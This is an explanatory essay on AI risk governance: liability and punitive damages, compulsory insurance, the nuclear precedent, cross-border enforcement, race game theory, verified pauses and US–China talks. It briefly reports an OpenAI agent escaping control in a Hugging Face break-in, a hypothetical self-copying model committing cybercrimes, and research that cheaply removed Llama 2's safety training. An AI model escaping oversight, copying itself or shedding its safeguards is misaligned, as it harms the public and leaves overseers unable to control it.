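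Weil also wants AI companies to face *strict liability*, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Plaintiffs would no longer have to prove negligence, a requirement that the post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* calls one of two main gaps in current law, along with the limits on punitive damages. US law already applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

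In the example above, the company can't pay $450 billion of the $500 billion loss. With a 1 per cent chance of disaster, it can therefore ignore $4.5 billion of the expected loss. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance of a near miss. To make the company take that $4.5 billion into account, a court would have to award $45 billion in punitive damages after a near miss. If the precaution halves both chances, it now saves the company $2.25 billion in expected punitive damages as well as the original $0.25 billion. The total equals society's saving, so the company buys the precaution.

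After an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, the court would have to estimate how likely such an escape had been to cause a mass disaster. In the example, an expert's estimate of 1 per cent would support an award of $45 billion, but an estimate of 0.01 per cent would support only $450 million. The award also has to grow as near misses become rarer. If the chance of a near miss were 5 per cent, the court would need to award $90 billion, which the company doesn't have.

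A company might also prevent the near misses without preventing the disaster. In the example, a $1 billion measure that halved only the chance of a near miss would still save the company $2.25 billion, but it would leave the catastrophic risk unchanged. Weil acknowledges this danger and would make the award depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm also reduces the larger risk. An agent that escaped its developer's control would then lead to a larger award than a chatbot that gave bad medical advice. That seems sensible, but the court would also have to estimate that reduction in risk.

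Even under strict liability, plaintiffs must prove causation, which is already difficult in chatbot cases. After a biological attack, it might turn out that the attacker had used several models along with published research, and each developer could say that its model made no difference. Trout expects developers would escape liability for various harms arising from many interacting AI agents, because the cause would be so hard to attribute.

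Liability also falls short when victims die, because their relatives or estates must bring the claims, and a disaster that killed whole families might leave few people to do so. Most US states also compensate relatives mainly for their own losses, such as income and companionship, and not for what the victim lost by dying. Weil's proposal partly avoids this problem because the victims of a near miss can sue while the company is still solvent, but it doesn't help if a disaster happens without an earlier near miss.

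The US Constitution may be the largest obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. For a near miss that did $10 million in damage, that suggests a limit of just under $100 million, far below $45 billion. The Court has sometimes counted harm that nearly happened. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), it upheld a $10 million punitive award on top of $19,000 in actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff much more. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who aren't part of the case, which would exclude nearly all the potential victims of an AI catastrophe. A legislature could instead impose a civil fine for near misses, though the constitutional ban on excessive fines would still apply.

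*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) rejects the view that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. By February 2026, Weil's framework also included compulsory insurance, with the required cover rising as models gained more dangerous capabilities (Harvard College, 2026). Shavell's model only partly supports making liability central. It favours using liability and regulation together while companies can pay for much of the harm, and regulation alone when they can pay for very little.

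### Whether insurers could act as regulators

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect a company, charge more for risky conduct, refuse cover or require safeguards. But insurance creates *moral hazard*, because a company that passes its losses to an insurer has less reason to be careful. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, asks when insurers' efforts to prevent accidents outweigh this moral hazard.

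Trout argues that insurers can help most with rare, large accidents that hurt people other than the company's customers. Unlike customers, these people can't put pressure on the company by refusing to buy an unsafe product. One of the paper's examples is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. OpenAI's agent did something fairly similar at Hugging Face.

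Trout puts more weight on the race for market share, safety research that rivals can copy, and overconfident founders than on frontier AI developers' inability to pay damages. One company's accident could also damage the whole industry's reputation. An insurer covering several developers could fund research they all need, and its annual premiums would make managers pay for the risk of a disaster they might otherwise leave to their successors.

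Developers are unlikely to buy this cover voluntarily. A company has little reason to insure against losses it would never pay, and overconfident managers may underestimate the rest. Trout reports that existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure. The paper therefore recommends making insurance compulsory, but only for catastrophic risks and a few major developers. It favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a *mutual*, which the insured companies own together, so that each has a financial reason to watch the others. A developer could not meet the requirement by setting up an insurer that covered only itself.

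Evidence from the oil and gas industry gives some support to compulsory insurance. The economist Judson Boomhower found in 2019 that an insurance requirement for producers in Texas improved environmental outcomes, mainly by changing the behaviour of small companies or driving them out of the market. However, those companies caused familiar kinds of damage that insurers could afford to cover.

A $20 billion policy would make little difference in the $500 billion example. Halving the chance of disaster would save the insurer only $0.1 billion in expected claims. Even if the insurer passed all of that on in lower premiums, the company would gain only $0.35 billion from a $1 billion precaution. The government could close the gap by charging a premium for the losses that private insurers can't cover, an option Trout mentions. The precaution would cut the premium on the remaining $430 billion from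 $4.3 billion to $2.15 billion, more than enough to persuade the company to take it. This premium would really be a tax on risk, and the government would have to estimate the risk to set it.

Private insurers have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Without past losses, an insurer might put the yearly chance of a $20 billion claim anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The premium needed to cover expected claims would then be anywhere from $20 million to $200 million. If the insurer charges too little, it may go bankrupt when its customers need it. If it charges every developer $200 million, the premium gives none of them a reason to become safer.

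### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear insurers began with almost no record of accidents. They put much of each premium into a reserve and refunded money about ten years later if claims stayed low, so a mistaken estimate of the risk cost careful operators less. In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout argues that nuclear power is a useful precedent for AI and points to insurers' use of causal models to set premiums. Nobody yet has the failure rates needed to build such a model for frontier AI.

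The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created the US system of nuclear liability. The owner of a large power reactor must now buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all such reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, whoever was at fault. With about 95 reactors, the total comes to roughly $16 billion. After a serious enough accident, operators give up their main legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

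The industry owes nothing beyond the total. Congress has promised to consider further compensation but has not guaranteed it. The Supreme Court upheld an earlier version of the cap in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), partly because a guaranteed fund may be worth more to victims than the right to sue a bankrupt company.

The fund has easily covered US accidents so far. After the accident at Three Mile Island, insurers began helping evacuated families within days and paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. A worse accident could exhaust the fund. In 2016, Japan's government estimated that the Fukushima disaster would cost about 21.5 trillion yen (then nearly $190 billion), including decontamination and dismantling the reactors.

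This kind of coverage would be harder to arrange for AI because there are so few frontier developers. Eight companies would have to promise $2 billion each to create a $16 billion fund, and some might fail before an accident happened. The cap would also weaken deterrence. If the company in the $500 billion example could owe no more than $16 billion, the $1 billion precaution would save it only $0.08 billion. Nuclear operators have a similar incentive problem, but they also need licences and must admit government inspectors. Price-Anderson is therefore a better precedent for compensating victims quickly than for replacing safety regulation.

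### Proposals to make suing easier

In 2026 a US House Democrat released draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic risks. By contrast, the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers that publish specified information about their models from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI.

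The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and will apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but they don't have to prove negligence. If technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, which could help families in chatbot cases.

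In Shavell's terms, these measures mostly raise *q*, the chance that a company faces a successful claim, and leave *y*, the amount it can pay, unchanged. That could greatly improve deterrence for chatbot injuries. In the $500 billion example, however, raising *q* from one half to one would increase the company's saving only from $0.125 billion to $0.25 billion, so the company would still decline the precaution.

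## Rules for risks that cross borders

Courts and officials can make a company pay or stop what it is doing only if they have power over the company or something it values. AI makes this harder in three ways. A foreign company can harm people in a country where it has no office, staff or bank account. Once a developer has published a model, people abroad can copy it, and nobody can recall the copies. And if a government restrains its own developers, a rival government may let its developers go faster, leaving much of the danger in place. Threatening to close a market works against many foreign companies, but it does little about copied models and almost nothing about a rival government.

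### Reaching a foreign company

The EU has leverage over foreign companies mainly because they want to sell there. The AI Act applies to any company that places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. It also covers some foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU. Most foreign providers of general-purpose models must appoint a representative in the EU. If a provider breaks the rules, the European Commission can fine it or have the model withdrawn from the market.

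Fining a foreign company works only if it has European business to lose. A company that makes €2 billion a year in profit from European customers would rather pay a €600 million fine than leave, but one that earns nothing in Europe can ignore the fine unless a court in its home country will collect it. US courts generally don't enforce foreign governments' fines. The European Commission has leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic, which it reportedly plans to investigate, because both have many European customers.

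Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition to police, shows what happens without that leverage. It built its database by copying people's photos from the web. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* describes complaints that privacy groups filed in five European countries in May 2021, under data-protection laws that can apply to foreign companies. France fined Clearview €20 million in October 2022 and gave it two months to comply, after which it would owe €100,000 a day. According to IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI*, the company sent no proof of compliance, so the regulator added €5.2 million in daily penalties. The Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024, Fortune (2024) reported. According to Solomon (2025), a Greek newsroom, European penalties had reached roughly €100 million by April 2025, and Clearview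 had paid none of them.

EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* shows that the Dutch regulator established that Clearview had processed people's data without a legal basis, but Clearview told Biometric Update that it has no place of business or customers in the EU and that the decision is "unenforceable". Americans have had more success. In March 2025 a federal judge in Illinois approved a settlement that gives people in the database a 23 per cent stake in Clearview. By the company's own count, the database has grown from over 3 billion images at the time of the complaints to more than 50 billion in 2024.

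European regulators have few good options left against Clearview. Italy's regulator was seeking help from the US Federal Trade Commission just to formally notify the company of its €20 million fine, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*. The Dutch regulator wants to hold Clearview's managers personally liable, which might deter them from travelling to Europe but wouldn't get any photos deleted.

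A present harm can therefore face the same obstacle as a catastrophic risk, but the stakes differ. A company that stays out of the European market to avoid its rules could still build a model that helps someone start an epidemic there. Closing the market to that company would not prevent this, because the company is already outside it.

### Recalling a published model

In January 2025 Italy's data-protection regulator ordered DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights of its R1 model and run it without the company's involvement. The weights take up about 700 gigabytes, so they fit on an ordinary external hard drive and take about an hour and a half to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

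Anthropic could comply with the export-control directive in June 2026 because its customers never held the weights. Once a developer has published a model's weights, an order to that developer doesn't bind anyone who has downloaded them. If users had made 10,000 copies and governments deleted 99 per cent of them, 100 would remain, and anyone with one of those could make more.

The developer also cannot rely on safeguards it built into the model. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. A developer can release a corrected version, but people who want the dangerous one will keep it.

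Governments can still make misuse harder after a developer publishes a model's weights. Websites can stop hosting the weights, and cloud companies can refuse to run the model, which would hinder anyone without suitable hardware. But these measures require separate orders to many companies in many countries. A rule that applies before publication is more promising, though it binds only developers in the country that adopts it. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Beijing is courting other countries with open-source AI. If the United States banned the publication of dangerous weights, it would still have to persuade China to do the same.

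### When one country restrains and another races

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or let them race. If both restrain, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each country that races also makes a disaster more likely, which lowers both countries' expected payoffs by *h*. The table gives country A's payoff first.

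| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | −*h*, 4 − *h* |
| **A races** | 4 − *h*, −*h* | 2 − 2*h*, 2 − 2*h* |

If B restrains, A does better by racing when 4 − *h* is more than 3, so when *h* is below 1. If B races, A does better by racing too when 2 − 2*h* is more than −*h*, so when *h* is below 2. The result depends on the size of the shared loss:

- **Below 1**, racing pays whatever the other country does. At *h* = 0.5 both race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by restraining. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*.
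- **Between 1 and 2**, each country wants to restrain only if the other does. At *h* = 1.5 a lone racer gets 2.5, which is worse than 3, but a country whose rival races gets −1 by racing and −1.5 by restraining.
- **Above 2**, restraint pays whatever the other country does.

In the middle range, the outcome depends on trust. If A thinks B will show restraint with probability *p*, restraint is A's better choice when *p* is greater than 2 − *h*. At *h* = 1.2, A must be more than 80 per cent confident that B will show restraint, but at *h* = 1.8, more than 20 per cent is enough. Inspections can help a great deal in this range by raising *p*. When *h* is below 1, they don't help unless cheating also carries a penalty.

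These thresholds are high in practice. If one unit is worth $1 trillion to a country and each life is valued at $13 million, a disaster that killed a million of its citizens would need a probability of about 8 per cent for *h* to equal 1. A disaster ten times as large would need less than 1 per cent. The governments must also agree about the danger. If A thinks *h* is 0.5 and B thinks it is 1.5, A will race, and B will race in response.

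Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, analyse a more detailed game about superintelligence. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and vary how bad the catastrophe would be, how far ahead one country is, how much the winner gains and how uncertain the technology is. Three of their four outcomes correspond to the three ranges above. In the fourth, the leading country pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the other races because it sees a chance to overtake. Racing is hardest to avoid when the two countries are nearly level.

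Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly have a selfish reason to pause, because people see the danger as growing. They cite warnings from researchers and public polls, including one in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But the game depends on what governments believe, and the US government seems to put *h* below 1. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that President Trump has described beating China as his chief concern in AI.

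Some models reach a gloomier conclusion by leaving *h* out. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone always loses on that measure, so both race. The paper's reason is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while losing control of AI is a later one. That may be how many officials think, but the model can't show that racing is wise, because it excludes the shared loss.

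*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that share the risk of a catastrophe. Each bears only part of the danger its speed creates but keeps the commercial advantage of arriving first. When all three race, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent, a figure borrowed from a scenario. If one company slows almost to a stop, its rivals slow down somewhat too, and the chance falls to 57 per cent. A rule that slowed all three equally would cut it to 6 per cent. In this model, one party's restraint achieves only about a quarter of the reduction in risk that a common rule would.

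In the same model, the race disappears if every company publishes its research findings immediately, because no company can get ahead. Gan points out that published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Publishing could therefore ease a race between companies while helping another country catch up.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that when countries drop safety rules to compete, they all become less safe. Abiri argues that this policy rests on three false promises: that deregulation gives a country a lasting lead, speeds up innovation and improves national security. Against the first, Abiri cites evidence that the performance gap between US and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months.

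If leads are that short, a side gains less by racing alone and loses less by restraining alone. Suppose that, before subtracting *h*, the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3.2 and the payoff for restraining alone rises from 0 to 2. If *h* is above 0.2, each side then does better by restraining, whatever its rival does. But a lead of a few months could still be decisive if AI greatly speeds up AI research.

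Abiri's claim that rules don't slow innovation relies largely on research into environmental regulation. The claim is most convincing for rules that require little of developers. Publishing a safety framework, as California requires, takes little time away from developing models, so a country could adopt that rule even if it intended to race other countries to build advanced AI. Competition with China is a much better argument against a long pause than against most of the AI laws that US states have passed.

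### The duty to prevent cross-border harm

International law contains a duty that might apply to AI risks that cross borders. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail in British Columbia damaged farms and forests in Washington State. The United States and Canada agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. The tribunal required "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury, which farmers with damaged crops could provide.

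Later decisions turned this into a general duty of care. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid activities in its territory that significantly damage another state's environment. In 2025 the court advised that the duty also applies to greenhouse gas emissions, even though many countries contribute to the damage. Even when harm occurs, a state has broken the duty only if it failed to take reasonable precautions.

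Draft articles by the UN's International Law Commission (2001) come closest to covering a future AI catastrophe. They include activities with "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", and they would require governments to authorise such activities in advance, assess the risks and notify countries that might be harmed, which amounts to a licensing system. But the articles are not a treaty, and they cover only harm through an activity's "physical consequences". If someone used a model to help start an epidemic, the harm would be physical, though the developer's government could argue that the attacker caused it. The articles would be much harder to apply to stolen data.

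The duty is also hard to enforce. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it for disputes in general. A country that feared American or Chinese AI could invoke the duty in negotiations, but would probably never get a judgment.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has written the first binding international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention requires governments to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty mainly addresses present harms, such as discrimination and invasions of privacy.

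The treaty is not yet in force. As of October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026. According to the Council of Europe, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from its member states, and takes effect just over three months later on average. The EU isn't a member state, so the treaty still needs four more ratifications, including at least three from member states.

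The exemptions matter most for catastrophic risks. The convention doesn't apply to national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national-security interests. It also mostly excludes research on systems that aren't yet available. Governments can choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared it will apply the convention's principles to them directly, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely mainly on its AI Act, so ratification adds few new duties for companies there.

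The treaty provides for reports and meetings between governments but no fines. A secret military project or a dangerous test in a laboratory could fall entirely outside it.

### What the ozone and nuclear treaties could check

Two older treaties show what stronger international rules need. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons. The last column of the table shows the conditions that a treaty to pause frontier AI would face.

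| | Ozone | Nuclear non-proliferation | A pause on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of danger | A measured hole in the ozone layer | Two destroyed cities | Near misses, tests and expert judgement |
| What others can check | National reports; gases in the air | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Chips, data centres and training records |
| Inspectors | None on site | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | None yet |
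| Sanction | Limits on trade in the chemicals | Referral to the UN Security Council | Probably that the other side resumes |

Governments signed the ozone treaty before the science was complete. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and researchers confirmed its chemical cause only at about the time of signing. But the damage was already measurable, and companies were developing substitutes. Countries outside the treaty risked losing trade in the chemicals, while poorer members received money to help them switch. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that emissions of one banned gas were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. An AI treaty could not rely on air sampling to detect secret training runs.

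Nuclear inspectors have a clear quantity to look for. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and aims to discover within a month if that much readily usable plutonium is missing. Inspectors can still fail when a country hides whole sites, as Iraq did before 1991. They could count AI chips in a similar way, but the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model. To tell the difference, inspectors would need to see what the chips were doing, which could reveal methods that each country wants to protect.

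Sanctions would be a bigger problem. The IAEA refers violations to the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto, so the council would be unlikely to punish either one. Sanctions don't always work against weaker countries either. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a bomb three years later, and has kept its weapons despite years of sanctions. A US–China agreement would have to rely on each country's own ability to respond to violations.

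### How long a verified pause could last

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed an agreement between the United States and China called Plan A. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes the plan and tests what it would need. The two countries would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause development in 2035, when AI matched top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power and train models only in data centres that inspectors audit.

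Gan uses payoffs different from those in the game above. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that secretly resumes development gets 3.2 if it succeeds. If the other country finds out in time, it resumes as well and the cheat gets only 1. With a probability *c* of timely detection, cheating is worth

3.2 × (1 − *c*) + 1 × *c*.

The expected value of cheating falls to 2.5, the value of complying, when the chance of being caught, *c*, is about 32 per cent. Inspectors therefore don't have to catch most cheats to make cheating unattractive. But at that detection rate, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time, which seems alarmingly high if the result could be a catastrophe.

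Detection also has to come early enough for a response. In Gan's example, China or any other follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later could move faster. One begun a year into the pause would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and one begun after two years would need 5.7. Inspectors therefore have to work faster as the pause goes on, which costs more. After 18.9 months, the necessary inspections cost more than either country gains from the agreement, so the agreement no longer holds in Gan's game-theory model.

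If inspections cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, short of the 60 months intended for Plan A's pause. At double the cost, it would never start. All these estimates depend on assumed payoffs and costs, so they can't show when a real agreement would fail. The mechanism is more convincing than the timing, and it suggests that a treaty limiting training but not the supply of new chips would become harder to enforce every year.

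The benefit of a pause is just as sensitive to assumptions. In the model, a 24-month pause by both countries cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent if the danger ends for everyone once the first country safely reaches the most advanced AI. If the other country's programme remains dangerous until it gets there too, the chance is still 79 per cent after the same pause. An agreement that covered the pause but not what each country did afterwards might therefore achieve very little.

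### The US–China talks of 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time, but they have put very little about it in writing.

After the Beijing summit in May, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covered beef, soybeans and Boeing aircraft but didn't mention AI. A Chinese account, Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, says the leaders agreed there to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that they signed nothing on guardrails.

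The September summit in Washington produced the only written commitments on AI that both the US and Chinese governments have published. Their lists of outcomes agree on an AI dialogue that would next meet by November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) describes the dialogue as a way to exchange views on risks and benefits. Neither commitment limits what a developer may build. Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

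In public at that summit, Xi called for keeping AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

The claims about the November meeting in Shenzhen go further, but they rest on officials' statements. The leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes a narrower version from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The narrower version would allow an AI system to choose targets in a small attack by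 itself.

Voice of America reported in November that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it will work. The agreement has parties responsible for complying and a rough standard, but no known way to prove compliance and no penalty for violations. It also concerns military use of AI, so even a precise version would not address a company that lost control of a model.

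If an AI agent from one country broke into a power company in the other, a quick explanation through the incident channel might still stop officials from mistaking an accident for an attack. But the channel wouldn't let either government check that the other had stopped training a model.

Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. In Gan's model, such limits would give inspectors more time, because a follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring that follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But China may see little reason to accept a pause that preserves an American lead, particularly while the United States is trying to widen it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December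 at the G20 summit in Miami.

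## Whether warnings of catastrophe draw public attention from present harms

Licensing laws and treaties need public support, and campaigners often try to win it by warning of catastrophe. Critics object that these warnings draw attention away from people AI is already hurting. Experiments and surveys suggest that people who hear about catastrophe don't become less worried about present harms. But people can stay worried about those harms while hearing and talking about them less, and there is less evidence on whether the warnings have that effect.

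### The claim and its premises

In an open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and two colleagues, known for a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, such as the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They supported some of its proposals, including watermarks for AI-generated media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these.

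That June the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It argued that talk of AI destroying humanity suits technology companies and hinders regulation of the harms AI is causing now. According to *Big bang, low bar*, a paper critical of the editorial, *Nature* called instead for "serious discussion about actual risks, and action to contain them".

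The argument has four premises:

1. People and institutions have limited attention.
2. Warnings of catastrophe win a large share of it.
3. Present harms get less attention as a result.
4. Governments therefore do less about present harms.

Limited public attention doesn't necessarily mean that warnings of catastrophe displace present harms. Suppose a newspaper runs 80 stories a month on present harms from AI and 20 on catastrophe, and a year later it runs 90 and 120. The share about present harms has fallen from 80 to 43 per cent, but their number has risen, and the extra space has come from subjects other than AI. The warnings would have displaced present harms only if the paper ran fewer stories about them than it would have run without the warnings.

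Critics also have to show that the warnings caused any loss of attention to present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, points out that ChatGPT increased interest and investment in AI, which may have led to more concern about existential risk. It accepts that warnings could distract people somewhat if they are very abstract, concern only systems that don't exist yet and explicitly play down current harms.

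Gebru and colleagues also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" leads people to hold the software responsible, when its builders should be accountable. This argument doesn't depend on limited attention, because someone could worry as much as ever about biased software and still blame the wrong party. It seems to be the most interesting version of the complaint, and few researchers have tested it. The state lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in are some evidence against it, since officials took rogue agents seriously and still sued the developer.

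Some people who fear extinction make the opposite charge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, has complained that smaller present-day problems derailed work on preventing extinction. A company that stops its chatbot from making racist remarks may appear to have dealt with safety, although the same methods might not control a much more capable system. In the 2023 *Time* article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, however, Brauner and Chan argued that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats.

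### Three experiments with headlines

In the best direct test, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

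Each participant read either five headlines with their opening lines or none. One group read only about existential threats, another only about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third only about AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

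The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's average ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not measured | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not measured | +0.12 |
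| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If reading about catastrophe distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell, by 0.42 points in Study 2, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. The larger Study 3 didn't reproduce it. Its figures imply a true effect between about −0.2 and +0.4, so a drop as large as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely, at least among Americans. In Study 1, reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. Participants in Study 3 thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

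Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI catastrophe, responded to the paper by saying publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the fear that one group of campaigners would weaken the other's influence on policy hadn't come true either.

Participants in the experiments read five headlines once and answered questions immediately afterwards, whereas the critics worry about months of coverage. Repeated warnings might gradually change what people care about, or people might stop noticing them. By 2024, the participants who saw no headlines had also lived through a year of public warnings about extinction. The experiments therefore measured only the effect of adding five headlines to that coverage.

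Rating scales also let participants give both bias and extinction nine out of ten, whereas an editor has only one front page and a minister may have time for only one bill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that the experiments weigh against a simple version of the claim that warnings distract individuals from present harms, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Hoes was similarly cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

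### The finite pool of worry

Climate researchers have argued about a similar question for two decades. The psychologist Elke Weber suggested in 2006 that people have a *finite pool of worry*, so when they worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. She cited research on farmers in Argentina whose concern about politics fell as their concern about the climate rose. Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal (2012) found that public concern about climate change in the United States and Europe fell as economic conditions got worse in the recession after 2008, which seemed to fit Weber's suggestion.

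The Covid-19 pandemic was a much harder test, because it gave nearly everyone a new and serious worry at once. Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little evidence that their concern about climate change had fallen. Respondents rated climate change a bigger threat than Covid-19.

However, Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh (2022) found that Twitter users posted less about climate change when the pandemic was worse. Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues (2023) then tested the two ideas separately, and found support for a finite pool of attention but not for a finite pool of worry. Their study is some of the best evidence against Weber's original hypothesis.

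This distinction probably explains much of the disagreement about AI. Hoes and Gilardi measured something close to worry, while the objection from *Nature* and other critics is mainly about attention. The comparison with climate isn't exact, because a pandemic and a warming climate are separate subjects, whereas extinction and biased hiring software both involve AI, so a story about one can remind readers of the other. The rise in concern about immediate harm in Study 1 suggests that this sometimes happens.

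### What the news covered and what people searched for

If catastrophe dominated news about AI's harms, a count of articles should show it. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected English-language articles from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find 12,385 that described negative effects of AI, and to sort those effects into seven categories. The table shows the percentage of each country's articles that mentioned each of four categories. An article could mention more than one.

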